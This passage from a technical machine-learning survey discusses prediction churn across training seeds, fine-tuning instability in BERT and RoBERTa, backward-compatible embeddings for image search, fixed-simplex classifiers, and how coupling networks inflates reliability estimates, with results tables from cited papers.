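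Their method, *twin-bootstrap*, trains two networks on separate bootstrap samples. It adds the same symmetric KL term as co-distillation, weighted by λ, and averages the two networks' predictions. Each sample contains about 63% of the original examples, so about 40% of them appear in both. The table gives the churn for one split into training and test data.

| Churn (%) | One network | Five seeds, one sample | Five samples | Twin-bootstrap |
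|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibitors) | 16.1 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| DILI (liver injury) | 16.8 | 17.0 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| AMES (mutagens) | 15.2 | 14.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| MOF-thermal (heat stability) | 21.8 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 7.7 |

Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds removes much of the seed noise, but it barely reduced churn on three of these datasets, so most of the churn there must come from the data. Averaging five networks trained on different samples worked on all the datasets, but it takes two and a half times as much computation as twin-bootstrap.

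Twin-bootstrap reduced churn most on MOF-thermal, by 14.1 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 7.1 points. Prastalo and Jablonka had chosen λ = 300 on BACE and used it everywhere. When they tuned λ on MOF-thermal itself, they got a value near 15, which reduced churn by 9.2 points with no loss of accuracy. On a pretrained image network, λ = 300 reduced accuracy by 26 points. Engineers who tune such a term on churn alone can therefore produce networks that agree because they have stopped learning the task.

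Churn can also be used to find fragile predictions, which takes less compute and leaves the training unchanged. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a network once and ranked the molecules by how much the two runs disagreed on them. The top 30% of this ranking contained 48 to 83% of the class changes that further retraining produced.

A network can also learn from runs that have already finished. *FLMNet* (2026) takes a network that predicts clicks on advertisements and trains it to match the pooled predictions of networks trained from several seeds. This improved its predictions, whereas further training on the labels made them worse from the first epoch. The labels contain no information about what networks trained from other seeds would predict, so training on them can't reduce the noise from a network's own seed. All of these comparisons start from one seed on one dataset, so they are better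 evidence that accuracy improved than that runs agree more.

### Scores for predictions and scores for features

Churn concerns only a network's output. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, scored the instability of predictions and hidden layers separately, and used these scores to test four methods other researchers had proposed for stabilizing fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on three small language tasks with ten seeds per method. All runs of each model started from the same pretrained network.

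They used three kinds of measure:

- The spread of the final score, which is its standard deviation across seeds.
- The disagreement between predictions, including the churn averaged over all pairs of runs.
- The distance between hidden layers, measured with CKA or after a Procrustes rotation, both of which disregard rotated axes.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also separates the first two kinds for larger language models. The table shows BERT's results on two of Du and Nguyen's tasks, which are to determine whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether one text follows from another.

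| Method | Paraphrase: spread of F1 | Paraphrase: churn (%) | Inference: spread of accuracy | Inference: churn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Mixout (randomly reuse pretrained weights) | 0.7 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 15.4 |
| Decay toward pretrained weights | 1.2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 17.9 |
| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 1.3 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| New random weights in the top five layers | 0.8 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

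On the paraphrase task, Mixout has the smallest spread in score, but it is one of the two least stable methods by both churn and the CKA of the top layer. The difference between spreads of 0.7 and 1.2 could be due to chance, since it comes from ten runs and 204 test pairs. Giving the top layers new random weights was the only method that improved on standard fine-tuning by every measure.

Measures of predictions and measures of features correlated less with each other than measures of the same kind did, and they diverged more when the runs were more stable. Across BERT's tasks and methods, the spread of the final score had a correlation of 0.73 with agreement between the measures. Any measure will detect the difference between a failed run and a successful one, but after a method has removed such large differences, low churn is weak evidence about the hidden layers.

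The two kinds of score differ most clearly in failed runs. With a higher learning rate, 9 to 13 of 20 runs did no better than always guessing the most common label. The hidden layers of these failed runs resembled each other more than those of the successful runs, presumably because their weights had hardly changed from the shared pretrained weights. Very similar features can therefore be a sign that fine-tuning failed.

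### Searching old embeddings with a new network

Image search companies have a practical reason to make a new network's features agree with the old one's. They store an embedding of every image in their collection, called the gallery, and compare each new query's embedding with the stored ones. If engineers replace the network, they have to recompute the embeddings for the whole gallery unless the new embeddings are comparable with the old ones.

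In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained one face recognition network on half of the people in a dataset and a newer one on all of them. The older network correctly identified 59.3% of the query faces when searching its own gallery, and the newer one identified 76.9% when searching its own. The newer network identified 0.0% when searching the older network's gallery.

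Their remedy, *backward-compatible training*, adds a second classification loss:

L(w_new, φ) + λ × L(w_old, φ).

φ is the new embedding network, w_new is its output weights, and w_old is the old network's frozen output weights. The loss trains the new network to embed each face where both sets of weights classify it correctly. With this loss, the new network identified 67.2% of the faces in the old gallery, more than the old network did. Shen and colleagues raised this to 70.7% by adding an output vector for each new person, computed as the average of the old network's embeddings of that person.

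They also tried penalizing the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of each image, which gave only 0.5%. They suspect this penalty is too local and restrictive. The result is still surprising, because a heavy enough penalty should make the new network copy the old one. It may depend on the penalty weight they chose.

Compatibility can pass through a chain of versions. Shen and colleagues trained three networks on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, each made compatible only with the one before. The third identified 36.1% of the faces in the first one's gallery, compared with 22.6% for the first network and 39.0% for the second. But adding a ReLU to the new embedding broke compatibility, reducing its success in the old gallery to 17.7%, probably because it could no longer have negative values.

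Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning*, leave both networks frozen and learn a map W from the new features to the old. This is alignment after training, as with Procrustes. A strictly orthogonal W can't adapt to a new kind of image, so Ricci and colleagues also use a relaxed version with the penalty

σ(a × (‖WWᵀ − I‖ − λ)) × ‖WWᵀ − I‖,

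where σ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1 and a sets how abrupt it is. The norm is zero for an orthogonal map, and λ is the departure from zero that the penalty tolerates. With λ = 1 and a = 10, stretching one axis by 20% gives a norm of 0.44 and a penalty of only 0.002, while stretching it by 50% gives a norm of 1.25 and a penalty of 1.16.

The table gives the search results across versions. The first three rows cover faces, and the others give the share of ImageNet photos whose nearest gallery photo has the right class.

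| New network | Old network, old gallery (%) | New network, old gallery (%) | New network, new gallery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, trained independently | 59.3 | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, backward-compatible | 59.3 | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| The same, with vectors for new people | 59.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 |
| Ricci and colleagues, twice as many classes, independent | 43.6 | 0.1 | 61.6 |
| The same, orthogonal map | 43.6 | 43.9 | 61.6 |
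| Ricci and colleagues, larger architecture, independent | 55.6 | 0.04 | 76.6 |
| The same, orthogonal map | 55.6 | 65.5 | 76.6 |

Backward-compatible training lowered the new face network's success in its own gallery by 2.5 to 3 percentage points. An orthogonal map avoids this drop because it changes no distances. But in one of the two cases, the orthogonal map left the new network hardly better than the old one at searching the old gallery. On photos of birds, the relaxed map raised success in the old gallery from 0.4% to 60.6%, and in the new one from 71.8% to 75.4%. Part of that gain probably comes from another term of the loss, which uses the photos' class labels.

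### Class directions chosen in advance

Networks can also share directions without either being trained to match the other. *Regular Polytope Networks* (Pernici, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) sets a classifier's output weights to the corners of a regular shape before training and never changes them, with no loss of accuracy. One such shape is the simplex, which has d + 1 corners in d dimensions, with equal angles between them. In two dimensions, the three class vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Training then moves the features of each class toward its fixed vector. *CoReS* (2021) uses this method to make networks compatible and reserves some corners for classes that engineers may add later.

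Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, prove that successive networks with the same fixed simplex are compatible on average. This means that a query from the new network is at least as close to the old network's gallery features of its own class as a query from the old network would be, and at least as far from those of other classes. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that each update gathers the features of each class more tightly around their vector, so it does not cover an update that makes a class more scattered.

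The classification loss aligns only the average position of each class, so Biondi and colleagues add a contrastive term:

λ × L − (1 − λ) × Σ log [s(oldᵢ, newᵢ) / Σ s(oldᵢ, newⱼ)].

The inner sum runs over the other images j in the batch, and s grows with the cosine between two embeddings. The term trains a new network to embed each image close to its own old embedding and away from the old embeddings of other images.

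In a test of 31 successive network versions on small ImageNet photos, the newer network searched the older network's gallery better than the older network itself did in 77% of the pairs of versions with the new method. The share was 2% with an earlier fixed-simplex method that has no contrastive term, and less than 1% with backward-compatible training. In a test with seven versions, two of which replaced the network with one trained from scratch, the shares were 95%, 5% and 0%, respectively.

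The comparison puts backward-compatible training at a disadvantage, because Biondi and colleagues had to adapt it to repeated fine-tuning with only a few stored images per class. After a single update on CIFAR-100, every method passed. The fixed simplex can also reduce accuracy. With two model versions on photos of birds, its average search accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 46.8% for plain fine-tuning.

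### Equal predictions and a failed probe

Search results measure whether images of the same class stay together, so they don't guarantee that a probe for another property will carry over. Suppose a photo app's network has two features and its animal score is the first one, so its output weights are (1, 0). A probe for "outdoors" reads the second feature. Two other networks make the same predictions. One has the features swapped and uses output weights (0, 1), and the other has the sign of the second feature reversed and still uses (1, 0).

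| Photo | First network | Swapped | Reversed | Old probe: first, swapped, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, outdoors | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 1, 2, −1 |
| Animal, indoors | (1, −2) | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) | −2, 1, 2 |
| No animal, outdoors | (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) | 2, −1, −2 |
| No animal, indoors | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) | −1, −2, 1 |

The old probe classifies two of the four photos correctly on the swapped network, which is no better than chance, and none correctly on the reversed network. The next table shows which losses would detect this problem.

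| Loss | First network | Swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Co-distillation term, compared with the first network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification loss with the old output weights | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| Mean squared distance from the old features | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Co-distillation can't help because the networks' predictions already agree, and the entropy penalty can't help because all three networks predict with equal confidence. Backward-compatible training would remove the swap, since the old output weights misclassify two of the swapped network's photos, but not the reversal, since those weights don't use the second feature. The squared distance and the contrastive term both penalize the swap and the reversal. For example, the first photo's old embedding has a cosine of 0.6 with its own embedding in the reversed network but 0.8 with the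 second photo's.

A fixed output vector of (1, 0), like backward-compatible training, would not prevent the second feature from being reversed. A full simplex would, because in two dimensions it has three classes. If the classes are animal, plant and vehicle, the log ratio of plant to vehicle is 1.73 times the second feature, so reversing that feature would swap the probabilities of plant and vehicle. In terms of the linear identifiability theorem, both networks have the same class vectors, so the map A between their features is the identity, and equal probabilities would imply equal features.

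In practice, separate training runs produce similar but not identical probabilities, and the arrangement of features within a class can still differ. If one network places indoor and outdoor photos of animals on opposite sides of the animal average, another run could swap the sides with little effect on the classification loss. A probe for "outdoors" depends on this arrangement, so keeping it consistent between runs probably requires a loss term that compares the networks image by image. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) makes a similar point about models of human movement. The usual losses for these models do not determine how the coordinates of two encoders relate, but paired examples of the same movement link them directly.

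### Inherited errors

Training a new network to agree with an old one makes the two no longer independent. This doesn't matter to a search company that only needs the new embeddings to work with the old gallery, but it is a serious problem for someone who retrains a network to check a measurement. If the first classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks, a second one trained to reproduce its features will probably rely on them too, and the same probe would then give the same wrong results on both.

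Coupling also inflates the reliability estimate. Suppose the real differences between items and the noise in a run both have a variance of 1, so the reliability of one run is 0.5. If the noise in two coupled runs has a correlation of 0.8, the runs differ as if each had independent noise with a variance of only 0.2. The remaining 0.8 appears in both runs and looks like a real difference between items, so the estimated reliability is 1.8/2 = 0.9. Averaging the two runs reduces the noise variance only to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for independent runs.

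The methods differ in how much the new network takes from the old one. A loss term that matches features image by image trains the new network to reproduce everything in the old features, including their errors. Backward-compatible training transfers only the old output weights. A fixed simplex sets a shared convention for directions without transferring anything a network has learned, and an orthogonal map fitted after training changes neither network. The last two are better for a researcher who wants both comparable coordinates and independent evidence.

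Learning from several networks weakens the influence of each but does not remove it. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) shows that a student held close to several teachers by a KL penalty can still acquire a behavior that only one of them has. If one teacher has a 50% probability of showing the behavior and another has a 1% probability, the penalty is lowest when the student's probability is about 9%. Mutual training carries a related risk that the networks soon become nearly alike, as happened in earlier work described in *Corroborative Learning* (2026). The paper also points out that the size of a difference between networks is not enough to tell whether it is useful information or an error.

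Researchers can still measure reliability by repeating the whole coupled procedure from new seeds, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues did when they compared networks from separate pairs. For backward-compatible training, this would mean starting two chains from independently trained first versions and comparing their latest networks after a rotation. Agreement between the chains would be evidence that the measurement is reliable, because it could not come from a shared first network, as agreement within one chain could.
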